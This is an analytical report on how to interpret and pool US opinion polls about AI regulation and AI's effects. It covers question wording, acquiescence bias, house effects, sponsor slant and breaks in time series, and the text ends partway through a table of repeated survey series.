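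TechNet measured the effect of its own arguments by asking the question twice. In between, each respondent answered 12 questions, almost all of which made the case for a national policy, citing more than 1,000 state bills, conflicting laws, struggling startups and China. Only one sentence gave the opposing view, that federal regulation is too slow and states should lead. TechNet then repeated the question with the introduction "Sometimes, people change their mind over the course of a survey." Support for a national policy rose from 71% to 75%.

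Four points is a small shift after so much persuasion. However, the 71% was not a neutral baseline, because respondents had already answered two questions about foreign rivals overtaking the United States and one asking them to agree that a single national standard is important for keeping the country competitive. Since everyone saw these questions, there is no way to tell how much they raised the first result. TechNet could have measured this by asking a random half of the sample the main question first.

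Arguments can shift results much more when the pollster builds them into the answer that respondents judge. In Common Sense Media's poll, 59% of voters opposed the ten-year block when asked about the provision. When the answer included the reason that the block could weaken protections for children online, 70% said Congress should not prohibit state laws. And 81% agreed that AI is exciting but risky and that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". The same people answered all three questions, so the sample can't explain the 22-point range. The range comes from asking people to endorse a slogan, because someone who is unsure about preemption can easily agree that AI brings risks and that things are moving fast.

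### A pause that survived rewording

Wording doesn't always matter this much. In March 2023, more than 1,000 people in technology signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in some AI development. The first of YouGov's two April polls, which quoted the letter's warning, found 69% in favour of a pause and 13% against. In the second poll, YouGov ran a split-ballot experiment with three versions of the question to test whether the warning had produced that result.

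| Version (April 2023) | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, the proposal alone | 57% | 22% |
| YouGov, with the letter and its warning | 61% | 19% |
| YouGov, with the letter and its critics' reply | 60% | 20% |
| Rethink Priorities, with both sides and a neutral option | 51% | 25% |

YouGov concluded that the wording seemed to have little effect, which is a slightly stronger claim than the experiment supports. Each version went to only about 333 people, so the 4-point difference between the first two has a margin of error of about 7.5 points before any allowance for weighting. A real effect of 10 points would not be surprising. However, the warning did not create the majority, since 57% supported a pause without it.

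The larger change was an 8-point drop in support between the first poll and the second version, which used exactly the same wording. Chance would not normally produce a drop that large in a group of that size. By then the letter was older news, and the pause question came after the extinction questions instead of before them. The context of a question evidently mattered at least as much as the sentence about risks.

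Later in April, Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, asked 2,444 adults. Its question referred to "some" technology leaders instead of more than 1,000, mentioned others who disagreed, and offered a neutral option, which 20% chose. Another 4% didn't know. Support dropped to 51%, but opposition rose only to 25%. Among people who took a side, 67% were in favour, compared with 72% to 76% in YouGov's three versions. So the neutral option accounts for part of the lower support, and the softer wording or the different sample accounts for the rest. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) found a similar result two years later, with 67% in favour, 16% opposed and 17% not sure.

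Support for the pause varied much less than support for preemption because all the 2023 versions proposed the same six-month pause and changed only the accompanying arguments. The preemption polls changed the proposal itself or the alternative to it. On this evidence, arguments placed next to a fixed proposal move the result by a few points, while changing the options people choose between can move it by 30 or more. This evidence covers only two topics, and arguments might more easily turn people against a proposal they care less about.

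### The tendency to agree

Many polls on AI ask people to agree or disagree with a statement. Some respondents agree with whatever they read because they are inattentive, polite or unsure, which survey researchers call acquiescence bias. Hill and Roberts (2022), in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, measured it by giving random groups opposite versions of the same statement. In one group, 80% agreed that "Presidential candidates should accept the outcome of elections even if they narrowly lose". If the wording made no difference, 80% should also have disagreed with the version saying that candidates "need not accept" the outcome, but only 52% did.

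The 28-point gap is one of the larger ones. Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026), in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, reanalysed the true-or-false questions about the 2016 election in Hill and Roberts's American survey and found an average gap of 14.7 points. When they repeated the experiment in August 2025, the gap was 11.7 points on Lucid, the platform Hill and Roberts had used (now owned by Cint), and 4.9 points on a better panel. They attribute most of the difference to inattentive and fraudulent respondents, and found that attention checks did not remove the problem.

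The original study also reported that less educated people were more prone to the bias. In a correction, Hill and Roberts (2025, *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*) traced this to 14 respondents whose missing education had been recorded as −3105. Without them, the relationship reversed, and more educated people appeared more prone to the bias. On the better panel, Cruz and colleagues found no relationship. Analysts should therefore not correct more for one education group than another.

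#### Correcting with reversed items

Suppose that a pollster gives half the sample a statement and the other half its opposite. Let *A* be the share who agree with the statement and *D* the share who disagree with its opposite. If the tendency to agree adds *b* to the first and takes *b* from the second, then

true share = (*A* + *D*) / 2 and *b* = (*A* − *D*) / 2

For the statement about elections, the true share is (80 + 52) / 2 = 66% and the bias is 14 points. A single agree-or-disagree statement is therefore off by half the gap between versions, which is about 2.5 points on the better panel and 7 on the worse ones.

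The method assumes the bias is equally strong in both directions and that the two statements are opposites. The second assumption can easily fail. Hill and Roberts reversed a claim that American officials planned the attacks of 11 September 2001 by stating that officials "tried to prevent" them. Someone who thinks officials were merely careless would reject both statements. This was the only conspiracy question on which the gap was in the opposite direction.

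TechNet's statements would be hard to reverse. One combined the claim that state and local authorities may lack the knowledge to spot security vulnerabilities with the claim that they should not set national security standards, and a person could accept either claim without the other. TechNet's summary then dropped the word "national" and reported that 68% thought these authorities "should not set security standards", a much stronger claim than the one people had agreed with.

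When a pollster has asked only one version of a question, the analyst can use the measured gaps between versions as a range of adjustments. For example, Verasight found that 35% agreed and 37% disagreed that AI's benefits outweigh its risks. Cruz and colleagues count "not sure" as halfway between agreeing and disagreeing. If "neither" is treated the same way, a gap of 4.9 to 14.7 points lowers the lead of "agree" over "disagree" by the same amount. Verasight's 2-point lead for the negative side then becomes about 7 to 17 points, much closer to the results of polls that asked respondents to choose between two opposing statements.

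TechNet's 11 agree-or-disagree statements all favoured its position, and agreement ranged from 60% to 72%. Even after the largest correction, agreement would still lead disagreement by more than 20 points on every statement. The one-sided content probably affected these results more than the tendency to agree did. Both adjustments are rough because Hill and Roberts mostly tested claims of fact, many of them obscure, and nobody has shown that the bias is the same size for opinions about AI.

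It is safer to show respondents both statements and ask which they think is right, as Cruz and colleagues recommend. Demand Progress and Blue Rose Research mostly do this, though their polls have other faults.

### Surveys that brief respondents first

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation presents respondents with arguments from both sides, after experts from each side have reviewed the text. Its *Nine Major Proposals for Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2024) covers a survey of 3,610 registered voters, and its *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers a follow-up with 1,202 adults.

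In the Program for Public Consultation's questionnaire *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), respondents first read about what AI does well and badly. They then consider a proposal to require tests for AI programs that make decisions about loans, jobs, medical treatment and the like. They rate five arguments for the proposal and five against, in alternating order, before saying whether they favour it. In 2025, 79% were in favour and 20% against. The year before, 81% were in favour.

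A majority found each of the ten arguments convincing. The share was between 77% and 84% for arguments in favour, and between 59% and 69% for arguments against. At least 43% of respondents (83 + 60 − 100) must have found both of the first two arguments convincing, although they contradict each other. These respondents may have seen merit in both, or may have tended to approve of whatever they had just read. The second possibility deserves some weight because Cint supplied part of the sample.

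The same questionnaire contains a small experiment on middle options. Before the final question, respondents rated the proposal from 0 to 10, with 5 labelled "just tolerable". The proposal got 6 or more from 70% of them and exactly 5 from 15%. If everyone above 5 later favoured the proposal and everyone below 5 opposed it, then 60% of those who chose 5 (9 of the 15 points) must have favoured it to bring the final total to 79%.

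Briefing surveys measure what people would think after hearing the main arguments. This is a legitimate thing to estimate, but it differs from current opinion, since most Americans will never read ten arguments about pre-testing. The Maryland surveys also can't show how much the briefing changed people's views, because respondents weren't asked for a verdict beforehand and no random group was left unbriefed. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a design that handles this better. In October 2025, 202 Americans deliberated on rules like those in Colorado's AI law, and the organisers compared them with a control group of 273.

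### The dispute over Blue Rose Research

Some accusations that a poll is slanted can be checked against its questions. In March 2026 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favours light regulation of technology, published *Polling as Propaganda*, an attack on *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis*, a set of slides by Blue Rose Research, a firm that does polling for Democrats. ITIF called the slides a messaging document. The slides include enough of the poll questions to test ITIF's main charges.

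ITIF's best point is that poll questions can pose false choices. Blue Rose asked whether government should give priority to helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if that limits tech companies' profits, or to helping those companies innovate, even if they profit "while eliminating jobs in the US". Respondents favored helping workers by 58% to 20%. Those who wanted both could only choose "not sure", which 22% chose. When ITIF quoted the question, however, it left out the strongest reason for helping companies, that it would help America outcompete the rest of the world. TechNet's question also poses a false choice, between one policy and fifty, but it leans in the opposite political direction.

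The charge of priming is weaker. ITIF objected that Blue Rose presented the economy as "rigged" and then counted the 64% who agreed as proof. But respondents chose between "rigged for the elite" and "mostly fair for everyone", with a "not sure" option. That survey ran in December 2025 and the questions on AI come from January and March 2026, so the wording could not have influenced those answers. The language about stacking the deck with new technology comes from the firm's commentary. ITIF is right that this commentary goes beyond the data. Blue Rose claims in its slides that voters see the cost of living and AI as "one unified threat", but none of the printed questions asked about that.

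ITIF also accused Blue Rose of burying its most balanced result, that 44% were optimistic about AI and 41% pessimistic, while leading with the 69% who thought an AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful. Both results are on the same slide, under a heading that begins "Americans aren't wholly anti-AI". The slide also has a result that ITIF didn't mention, that 18% were optimistic and 39% pessimistic about AI's long-term impact on society. The 44% to 41% split came from a question about the "future development" of AI. Net optimism was 24 points higher on that question, and ITIF presented its result as "actual public sentiment".

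ITIF's last charge is about a political advertisement claiming that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. The slides give no source for that figure, and ITIF is right to object to it. But the script is an example from separate experiments that measured how much each of more than 1,000 videos raised support for Democrats. The unsourced figure casts doubt on the firm's advertising and would affect the poll results only if respondents saw the video before answering, and nothing in the slides suggests that they did.

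### Which policy questions to pool

The dispute shows why a sponsor's politics are a poor guide to whether to use a poll. Each question should be judged separately, on its full wording and on what came before it in the survey.

Two policy questions can be pooled if they propose the same action, offer the same alternatives and include no argument. Their results need to be recalculated on the same denominator first.

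Analysts can adjust the result of a poll question if it differs from the others only in its format or in the arguments presented with it, and if an experiment has measured the effect of that difference. The adjusted estimate should reflect both the experiment's uncertainty and the uncertainty about whether its findings apply to AI.

Analysts should report a question separately if it changes the action or the alternative, asks people to endorse a slogan, or follows a briefing. They should quote its wording next to the result.

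| Question | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov on blocking state AI laws | Pool | States the action plainly, with no argument |
| YouGov's three versions of the six-month pause | Pool | Same proposal, and the experiment found no detectable difference |
| Rethink Priorities on the pause | Adjust | Same proposal, but with a neutral option |
| Verasight on benefits and risks | Adjust | A favourable statement with a measurable tendency to agree |
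| Institute for Family Studies and Common Sense Media on provisions in larger bills | Report separately | Opposition may be to the bill or the ten-year term |
| TechNet and Annenberg on national or state policy | Report separately | About who should lead, which is compatible with letting states add rules |
| TechNet after its arguments | Leave out | One-sided persuasion, and the earlier asking is already available |
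| Program for Public Consultation on pre-testing | Report separately | Opinion after a briefing |

Demand Progress's 52% to 35% result is a borderline case. The action in its question is nearly the same as in YouGov's, but the respondents were likely voters who had just answered five questions, three of them about the influence of technology companies or how much to trust them. The result belongs outside a pool meant to estimate opinion among all US adults. That leaves YouGov's question as the only one from that week that measures support for preemption among adults. In that poll, the public was split, with almost a third undecided.

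## Separating the pollster from the question

An estimate of support for preemption based only on YouGov's question depends entirely on YouGov's panel and methods, so if they lean one way, the estimate does too. Survey researchers call such a lean a house effect, meaning a steady difference between one polling company's results and those of others asking the same thing at the same time. To remove house effects, an analyst has to tell them apart from wording effects, and the published polls on AI rarely allow that.

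### Where house effects come from

Jackman (2005), in *Pooling the Polls Over an Election Campaign*, attributes house effects to how a company interviews, how it draws and weights its samples, when it calls, who its interviewers are, and how it words and orders its questions. Companies tend to settle on one set of procedures, so an error in one poll usually recurs in the next. Election analysts can count wording as part of the house effect because voting questions are so alike, but a model of AI polls should have a separate term for wording. Always showing or always hiding a "don't know" button is also a house effect, but it becomes a wording effect if the company varies it from client to client.

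Changing how a poll is weighted can have little effect on its results. The Argument's *How our surveys work* explains that the magazine writes and weights its own polls while Verasight collects the answers. In November 2025 the magazine stopped weighting by income, and its results moved by less than one point on average because the other weights already made most of the same adjustment. Extreme weights are riskier. The Argument describes a 2016 tracking poll that greatly overstated Donald Trump's support among Black voters because of one respondent, who sometimes counted 30 times as much as the average participant.

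Bogus respondents, who click through surveys for the reward, are a bigger problem for opt-in polls. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) tested 11,114 people from Cint's Lucid marketplace for Pew. Of these, 18% claimed at least one of four things that were almost certainly false, such as having visited the International Space Station or using a social network that Pew had invented. Many bogus respondents also pick options near the top of the list. When "should not be allowed to stay" came first in a question about undocumented immigrants, 43% chose it, and 34% chose it when it came second. Pollsters can balance this order effect by rotating the options, as Pew Research Center (2026) does with "more excited" and "more concerned", but the bogus answers stay in the total.

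The resulting error depends on the question. Let *f* be the share of bogus respondents, *q* the share of them who give a certain answer, and *t* the share of sincere respondents who give it. Then

error = *f* × (*q* − *t*)

The error is large for rare opinions, where *t* is close to zero, as in the Holocaust question that Roser cites. It disappears when bogus and sincere respondents answer alike. Good Authority identifies the opt-in poll as YouGov's for The Economist. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) reports that Pew repeated five of that poll's questions a month later with the same wording and format. Pew found that 3% of under-30s agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 20% in YouGov's poll. If every bogus respondent agreed, 17.5% of YouGov's under-30s would have to be bogus to explain the difference (17 / 97).

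That share is too small to explain another result from the same pair of polls. Among under-30s, 48% of YouGov's respondents took an anti-abortion position, against 23% of Pew's. With *f* at 17.5%, the largest possible error is 0.175 × 77, or 13.5 points, about half the gap. Either far more of the young respondents were bogus, or the sincere ones were unlike young Americans generally. The effect on a national topline is smaller because under-30s are only about a fifth of adults. A 25-point error among them moves the total by about 5 points if other age groups answer accurately.

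### How large they are where someone can check

Election polls can be checked against the actual result. Jackman studied 66 polls by five organisations before the 2004 Australian election, which the conservative Coalition won with 52.7% of the vote after the distribution of preferences. Differences between organisations made up 41% of the variation in the polls' results. An online poll run by the Australian National University understated the Coalition's vote by 5.7 points on average, and Roy Morgan, which mostly interviewed face to face, understated it by 4.9. Galaxy, a telephone pollster, was almost exactly right.

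Pollsters also share errors, which comparing them with one another cannot reveal. Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues (2018), in *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, compared 4,221 American polls with the results of 608 state-level races. The typical error (root mean square) was 3.5 points, about twice what most published margins imply. The polls' 95% intervals contained the result for 73% of Senate polls, 74% of polls for governor and 88% of presidential polls. On average, the polls for a given race shared an error of about 2 points. *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling* (2022) finds that polls also overstated support for the Democrats by about 2 points in the presidential elections of 2016 and 2020.

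For topics other than voting, the best test compares poll answers with government statistics. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* describes a 2021 study that gave the same questionnaire to 29,937 adults in six samples, weighted the samples the same way, and compared the answers with 28 official figures. The average error was 2.6 points for the three probability panels and 5.8 points for the three opt-in samples. Even the least accurate probability panel (3.0) was more accurate than the best opt-in sample (5.0).

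The ranking did not hold for every question. All three probability panels overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, while two of the opt-in samples were within a point. Probability panels evidently include too many politically engaged people, who are probably also more likely to have an opinion on AI laws. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* reports that all six samples were accurate on candidates' vote shares, but that the opt-in samples overstated the share receiving food stamps by 16 points. According to the report, other benchmarks or weights might have changed the comparison.

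Pew has a stake in this result because it runs a probability panel. Enns, Goranson and colleagues put Pew's questions to Verasight's panel and report that the panel was more accurate than all of Pew's opt-in samples, but Verasight has a stake in that result too. Neither test covers opinions, because there are no official figures to check them against.

Accuracy in elections is also a poor guide to accuracy on other questions. Mercer's sample had Trump and Kamala Harris tied at 48% each, close to the true result. After he removed suspected bogus respondents by three methods, Harris led by 3, 6 or 7 points. The sincere respondents leaned toward Harris and the bogus ones toward Trump, and the two errors had cancelled out. They might not cancel out in a question about AI.

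### House and wording in one equation

Leaving sampling error aside, a poll result is the sum of three parts:

result = opinion + house effect + wording effect

Suppose pollster A asks only question 1 and finds 52% worried, while pollster B asks only question 2 and finds 60%. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the opinion and leaves

8 = (house B − house A) + (wording 2 − wording 1)

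The 8-point gap gives one equation with two unknowns, the difference between the panels and the difference between the questions. B's panel could be 8 points more worried than A's, or the wording of question 2 could add 8 points. B's panel could even be 5 points less worried, with the wording adding 13. Larger samples would not help, and neither would more polls in which A asks only question 1 and B asks only question 2.

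One shared question solves the problem. In the invented results below, B has also asked question 1.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollster A | 52% | | |
| Pollster B | 47% | 60% | |
| Pollster C | | | 66% |

In the first column, B's result is 5 points below A's on the same question. In B's row, question 2 yields 13 points more worry than question 1. Pollster C shares no question with the others, so we can't tell how much of its 66% comes from the pollster and how much from the question. If C also asked question 2 and found 62%, C would be 2 points above B, and question 3 would yield 4 points more worry than question 2.

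An analyst can check a real collection of polls by drawing a line from each pollster to each question it has asked. If the lines connect everything into one network, the analyst can estimate all the differences. Estimates that depend on a long chain of polls are imprecise, however. Comparing C with A takes four results, and if each has a margin of error of 3 points, the comparison has a margin of 6.

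A further overlap would test the equation. If A asked question 2, it should find 65%. A very different result would mean that A's house effect changes with the question, as the formula for bogus respondents predicts it often will.

### The overlaps among polls on AI

YouGov provides most of the overlaps because it polls for many clients, including CBS News, The Economist and the Institute for Family Studies. Differences among its clients' polls can't all be house effects.

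The closest that several firms came to asking the same question in 2026 was on whether AI will reduce the number of jobs. YouGov (2026) asked it for The Economist, and CBS News (2026) had YouGov ask it again three months later. Quinnipiac, Gallup and Pew ask their own versions. Pew Research Center (2026) asks about the next 20 years and Gallup about the next 10, while the others set no date. Zhang and Dafoe detected no effect of the time horizon on such answers in their experiment, so the questions can provisionally be grouped together.

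| Poll (2026) | Sample | Expect fewer jobs |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov for The Economist, February | Opt-in panel | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March | Random telephone numbers | 70% |
| Gallup, May | Probability panel | 79% |
| CBS News with YouGov, May | Opt-in panel | 65% |
| Pew Research Center, June | Probability panel | 71% |

The two YouGov polls agree to within 2 points on the share expecting fewer jobs, but 7% expected more jobs in the Economist poll and 18% in the CBS one. The CBS question had no "not sure" option, while the Economist's published answers leave 18% unaccounted for, presumably people who were not sure. Without that option, 11 of those 18 points seem to have gone to "increase", 5 to "no effect" and only 2 to "decrease". Answer order may be the reason, since "increase" comes first in the CBS document. The Economist poll also covers only adult citizens (YouGov,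 2026), while the CBS poll covers all adults. A real rise in optimism is unlikely, since the share expecting fewer jobs rose by 6 points in a year in Gallup's polling and by 14 in Quinnipiac's.

The same pair also shows how harmonization can create a false house effect. If an analyst drops unsure respondents, the Economist figure rises to 77% while the CBS figure stays at 65%, leaving a 12-point gap between two polls by the same firm.

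YouGov's 63% is 7 points below the 70% Quinnipiac found a month later. The likelier cause is YouGov's "not sure" option, because Quinnipiac's interviewers don't offer one, and only about 5% of its respondents gave no opinion. Random clicking is a poor explanation. If a fifth of YouGov's respondents had answered at random, about 5% of the sample would have chosen "more jobs" by accident. That would leave about 2% who chose it sincerely, compared with the 7% who chose it in Quinnipiac's poll and 5% in Pew's.

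SSRS, which interviews Pew's panel, also polls for CNN. The Yeshiva World's *AI ANXIETY* (2026) reports that three-quarters of CNN's respondents in September were more fearful and concerned than hopeful and excited about AI's rapid growth. For Pew's results to match, about 62% of the people who chose its middle option (23 of the 37 points) would have to lean toward concern, which is easy to believe. SSRS worked on both polls but may not have used the same panel, since Pew has its own.

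The table shows what each overlap holds constant. The last row, on young people's views of the Holocaust, is not about AI but is the cleanest comparison of the five.

| Overlap | Same | Different | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for The Economist and for CBS News, jobs | Firm, nearly all the wording | Population, date, "not sure" | 2 points on fewer jobs, 11 on more |
| YouGov for itself and for the Institute for Family Studies, preemption | Firm | Wording, population, earlier questions | 21 points on opposition |
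| SSRS for Pew and for CNN, feelings about AI | Firm | Wording, middle option, date, perhaps panel | About 23 points on concern |
| Ipsos and Second Raven, benefits and drawbacks | Statement | Firm, sample, date, perhaps the options | 21 points on disagreement |
| YouGov and Pew, the Holocaust (under-30s) | Wording and format | Firm, sample | 17 points on agreement |

Neither the pollster nor the wording alone can explain all of these gaps. The first three are within a single firm, and the last two are between firms that used the same words. The Second Raven repeat is the weaker evidence for a house effect because 30% of its respondents took neither side, compared with 17% of Ipsos's, and Second Raven may have made it easier to give a neutral answer.

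### No election for opinions about AI

Even a fully connected set of polls shows only how pollsters differ from one another. Adding 5 points to every house effect and subtracting 5 from the estimate of public opinion leaves every expected poll result unchanged. Jackman solved this by fixing the last day of his model to the election result, and he writes that without it "the model unravels". There will never be an equivalent count of Americans who expect AI to destroy jobs, so the analyst has to fix the level by assumption.

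The most common assumption is that house effects sum to zero. Mark the Ballot (2012), an Australian blog that pools election polls, applies this to six polling houses. The method estimates opinion as the average of the houses, which assumes that their errors cancel out. In the 2004 Australian election, Jackman's five pollsters understated the Coalition's vote by 2.8 points on average, so the constraint would have put the Coalition just below 50%, even though it won comfortably.

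An analyst can also pick a trusted pollster and set its house effect to zero. The other polls then help track change or fill gaps, but the estimated level of opinion depends on that one firm. A probability panel with published methods is the natural choice, although there is usually more than one such panel.

A third approach is to state how big house effects tend to be and let the uncertainty widen accordingly. The analyst assumes that they follow a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation *d*, known as a prior. A poll with standard error *s* (its margin divided by 1.96) then gets a weight of

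1 / (*d*² + *s*²)

Large samples dominate the pooled estimate when *d* is zero, but all houses count almost equally when *d* is much bigger than *s*, because interviewing more people doesn't reduce a house effect. Jackman deliberately set *d* wide, at 7.5 points.

The next table applies these rules to the jobs question, using one poll per pollster: CBS News with YouGov (65%), Quinnipiac (70%), Pew (71%) and Gallup (79%). The margins of error are as published, except for Gallup's, which is assumed to be 2.2 points. The calculation ignores the few months between the polls.

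| Assumption | Expect fewer jobs | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| No house effects, weighted by precision | 72.0% | 1.2 |
| House effects sum to zero | 71.3% | |
| YouGov is right | 65% | 2.7 |
| Pew is right | 71% | 1.8 |
| Gallup is right | 79% | 2.2 |
| Prior with *d* = 2 points | 71.5% | 2.3 |
| Prior with *d* = 7.5 points | 71.3% | 7.5 |

The choice of reference pollster moves the estimate by 14 points. The choice of prior hardly moves it but changes the margin from about 2 points to more than 7. A 2-point margin is too small, since the four toplines have a standard deviation of nearly 6 points. Some of that variation comes from differences in wording and dates, so the right margin is probably between the two.

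House effects can also change, so Mark the Ballot used only the latest six months of polls. freerangestats.info's *Time-varying house effects in New Zealand political polls* (2017) let one pollster's house effect shift from the date it added an online sample. For polls on AI, a firm that changes its recruitment or interview mode should count as a new house.

### Sponsors and fielding firms

A model needs separate terms for the fielding firm, which affects who answers, and the sponsor, which affects what they are asked. Labelling a poll only "YouGov" or "Ipsos" would attribute the sponsor's slant to the firm's panel.

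A June poll that Ipsos (2026) ran for Groundwork shows how hard it is to measure a sponsor's lean. In a forced choice, 67% said AI would make the worker experience worse "by eliminating jobs and putting greater pressure on workers", and 30% said it would improve it by freeing up time. In its October poll for ABC News, 57% called AI bad for society. Ipsos ran both polls, so the 10-point gap isn't simply a difference between companies. It could come from the sponsor's phrasing or from the subject, because people may be gloomier about work than about society as a whole. If Ipsos had given a random half of the sample plain "better" and "worse" options, the difference between the halves would have measured the effect of the phrasing alone.

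To test for a sponsor lean across many polls, an analyst can:

1. Record which answer would suit each sponsor, before looking at the results.
2. Find a poll on the same quantity from an organisation without a stake, ideally by the same fielding firm.
3. Subtract that poll's result from the sponsor's, counting differences in the sponsor's favour as positive.
4. Average the differences and check whether the average is clearly above zero.

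Separating the pollster from the question takes more polls than most AI topics provide. All three sponsored polls on preemption differed from YouGov's own question in the direction their sponsor favored, but that would happen by chance one time in eight if the polls had no lean. The wording of the sponsored questions is much stronger evidence of a slant than this pattern.

Selective release can make a sponsor's published results lean even when every question is fair. Suppose a sponsor asks five equally fair versions of a question, whose results vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, and publishes only the most favourable result. The highest of five draws from a bell curve is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the published figure would be almost 6 points too high. Unpublished questions don't prove that this happened, since pollsters without a stake also hold results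 back. But if a sponsor refuses to share its full questionnaire, the analyst can't rule it out.

Excluding a sponsored poll is simple, and it is sensible when the question contains an argument or the questionnaire is secret. But if most of the excluded sponsors are on one side, the pooled estimate may be biased toward the other.

Giving a slanted poll less weight reduces its effect on the pooled estimate but doesn't remove it. If four neutral polls find 40% and a sponsored one finds 60%, giving the sponsored poll a quarter of the normal weight yields 41.2%. That is still too high if the extra 20 points are entirely slant, and if they aren't, the low weight discards useful information.

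Modelling the lean as a separate term is the best option in principle, but it needs several polls from the same sponsor, or from similar ones, along with neutral polls on the same quantity. With only one poll per sponsor and no prior on the size of the lean, the term absorbs the whole difference between that poll and the neutral ones, which has the same effect on the estimate as excluding the poll.

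### Which samples to include

Roser's rule of accepting only probability samples is simple, and the evidence on benchmarks supports it. A more recent argument for it comes from Pew Research Center, which says that people now use AI to fake survey answers at scale. Pew says this threatens opt-in polls but not its own panel, which nobody can sign up for.

Attempts to clean up opt-in samples have had mixed success. In Mercer's test, removing people who failed the trap questions cut the average effect of answer order from 7 points to 3. An automated screening service did almost as well but would have discarded nearly half the sample. Matching respondents to voter records, which political pollsters often do, raised the effect from 7 points to 9. Many honest people had refused to give their names and addresses, and some bogus respondents had supplied details that matched. *Improving measurement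 error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) instead uses Pew's benchmark data to model the wrong answers statistically. That approach is harder to apply to opinions about AI, which have no benchmarks.

Some polls don't fit either category. Verasight, for example, publishes one combined result for the people it recruits at random and those it finds online. The Argument's polls use the same mixture but interview only registered voters. An analyst can put these polls in their own category, or calculate the pooled estimate with and without them.

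On the jobs question, the inclusion rule matters less than the reference pollster. The three probability samples average 73%, and adding the CBS poll lowers that to 71%. Treating every opt-in poll as a separate house could distort the average more. Ten YouGov polls at 64% would lower it to 66% while adding only one house's worth of evidence. An analyst who includes them should first average the polls from each panel, or give them a shared house effect.

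The rule matters more for overall verdicts on AI, where the near-ties come from opt-in or mixed samples and the clear negative leads come mostly from probability samples. Most of the near-ties also came from agree-or-disagree statements, while the probability polls let people choose between opposing sides, so what looks like a house effect may be due to question format. This is the same problem as in the grid with two pollsters and two questions, with opt-in and probability samples in place of the two pollsters.

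YouGov's August 2025 poll adds a third combination of question format and sample type, a two-sided question put to an opt-in panel. Drawbacks led benefits by 11 points, compared with a 6-point lead for harm in Quinnipiac's telephone poll that April. This evidence suggests that question format explains more of the near-ties than sample type does, though the comparison is loose because YouGov asked about society and Quinnipiac about daily life. Pew or Gallup could supply the fourth combination by putting Verasight's statement to a random half of its panel.

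The case for excluding opt-in polls is much stronger for rare opinions and for young or Hispanic adults. Pew's benchmark study found that opt-in polls had an average error of about 11 points for both young and Hispanic adults, compared with 3.6 points on the probability panels. A claim such as "a fifth of young Americans want AI to replace humanity" should not enter a pool if only opt-in polls support it, however large their samples.

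## Measuring change over time

House effects and wording effects matter much less when one pollster asks the same question twice. Subtracting the older result from the newer one leaves

change in result = change in opinion + change in house effect + change in wording effect

If the panel and the wording stay the same, the last two terms are close to zero. A tendency to agree with statements might add 5 points to a topline this year, but it should add about the same next year and drop out of the difference. Analysts can therefore pool changes on weaker assumptions than they need to pool levels, but they learn only whether concern is growing and how fast, not how many people are concerned.

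### What breaks a series

Pew has asked about AI in daily life since November 2021, but it changed the question's wording after the first wave. That wave included a definition, that "artificial intelligence computer programs are designed to learn tasks that humans typically do", and gave recognizing speech or pictures as examples. From December 2022, Pew dropped the definition and asked about "artificial intelligence (AI)". Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) presents all the waves as one trend, with concern rising from 37% in 2021 to 52%. The first wave with the new wording found 38%, so the rise is 14 points without the 2021 wave, compared with 15 points with it. The definition could still have affected answers in 2021 if its effect hid a real change in opinion during 2022.

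Pollsters can also change how they interview people. Pew Research Center interviewed its panel entirely online until June 2024 and has since added some telephone interviews. In June 2025, 181 of 5,023 interviews (3.6%) were by telephone. Even if answering by telephone raised expressed concern by 30 points, the overall figure would rise by only about one point.

New answer options can distort a trend more. In an early March 2026 poll for The Economist, YouGov (2026) asked whether AI's effects on society would be "entirely" or "mostly" positive or negative, or equally both. 47% chose a negative answer and 16% a positive one. Three weeks later, YouGov's *AI* (2026) used the firm's older options, "very", "somewhat" and "neither positive nor negative", and found 46% negative and 31% positive. The negative share barely changed, but the positive share nearly doubled. A series combining the two versions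 would show optimism falling sharply in March and recovering by April.

Pollsters also change which people they ask. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), Pew used to ask about chatbot use only among people who had heard at least a little about chatbots. If an older percentage counts only those people, it overstates use among all adults and makes the rise since then look smaller than it was.

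Some breaks in comparability show up only as odd jumps in the results. YouGov (2025) reports that the share of American workers expecting AI to cut jobs in their industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025, while the share worried about losing their own job or hours barely moved (34% and 35%). YouGov describes the fall as a shift in how workers think, and it may be one. But when one answer drops 17 points and a closely related one stays flat, an analyst should compare the 2024 and 2025 questionnaires before accepting that explanation.

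### The repeated series

The table shows the share giving the negative answer in five series on Americans' general view of AI.

| Question | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew: more concerned than excited | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Gallup: more harm than good | | | 40% | 31% | 31% | 39% |
| Quinnipiac: more harm than good in daily life | | | | | 44% | 55% |
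| YouGov: negative effects on society | | | | 34% (Dec) | 40% (Mar), 41% (Apr), 47% (Jun) | 49% (Jan), 46% (Apr) |
| Annenberg: negative impact on the US | | | | | | 42% (Feb–Mar), 39% (Jun–Jul) |

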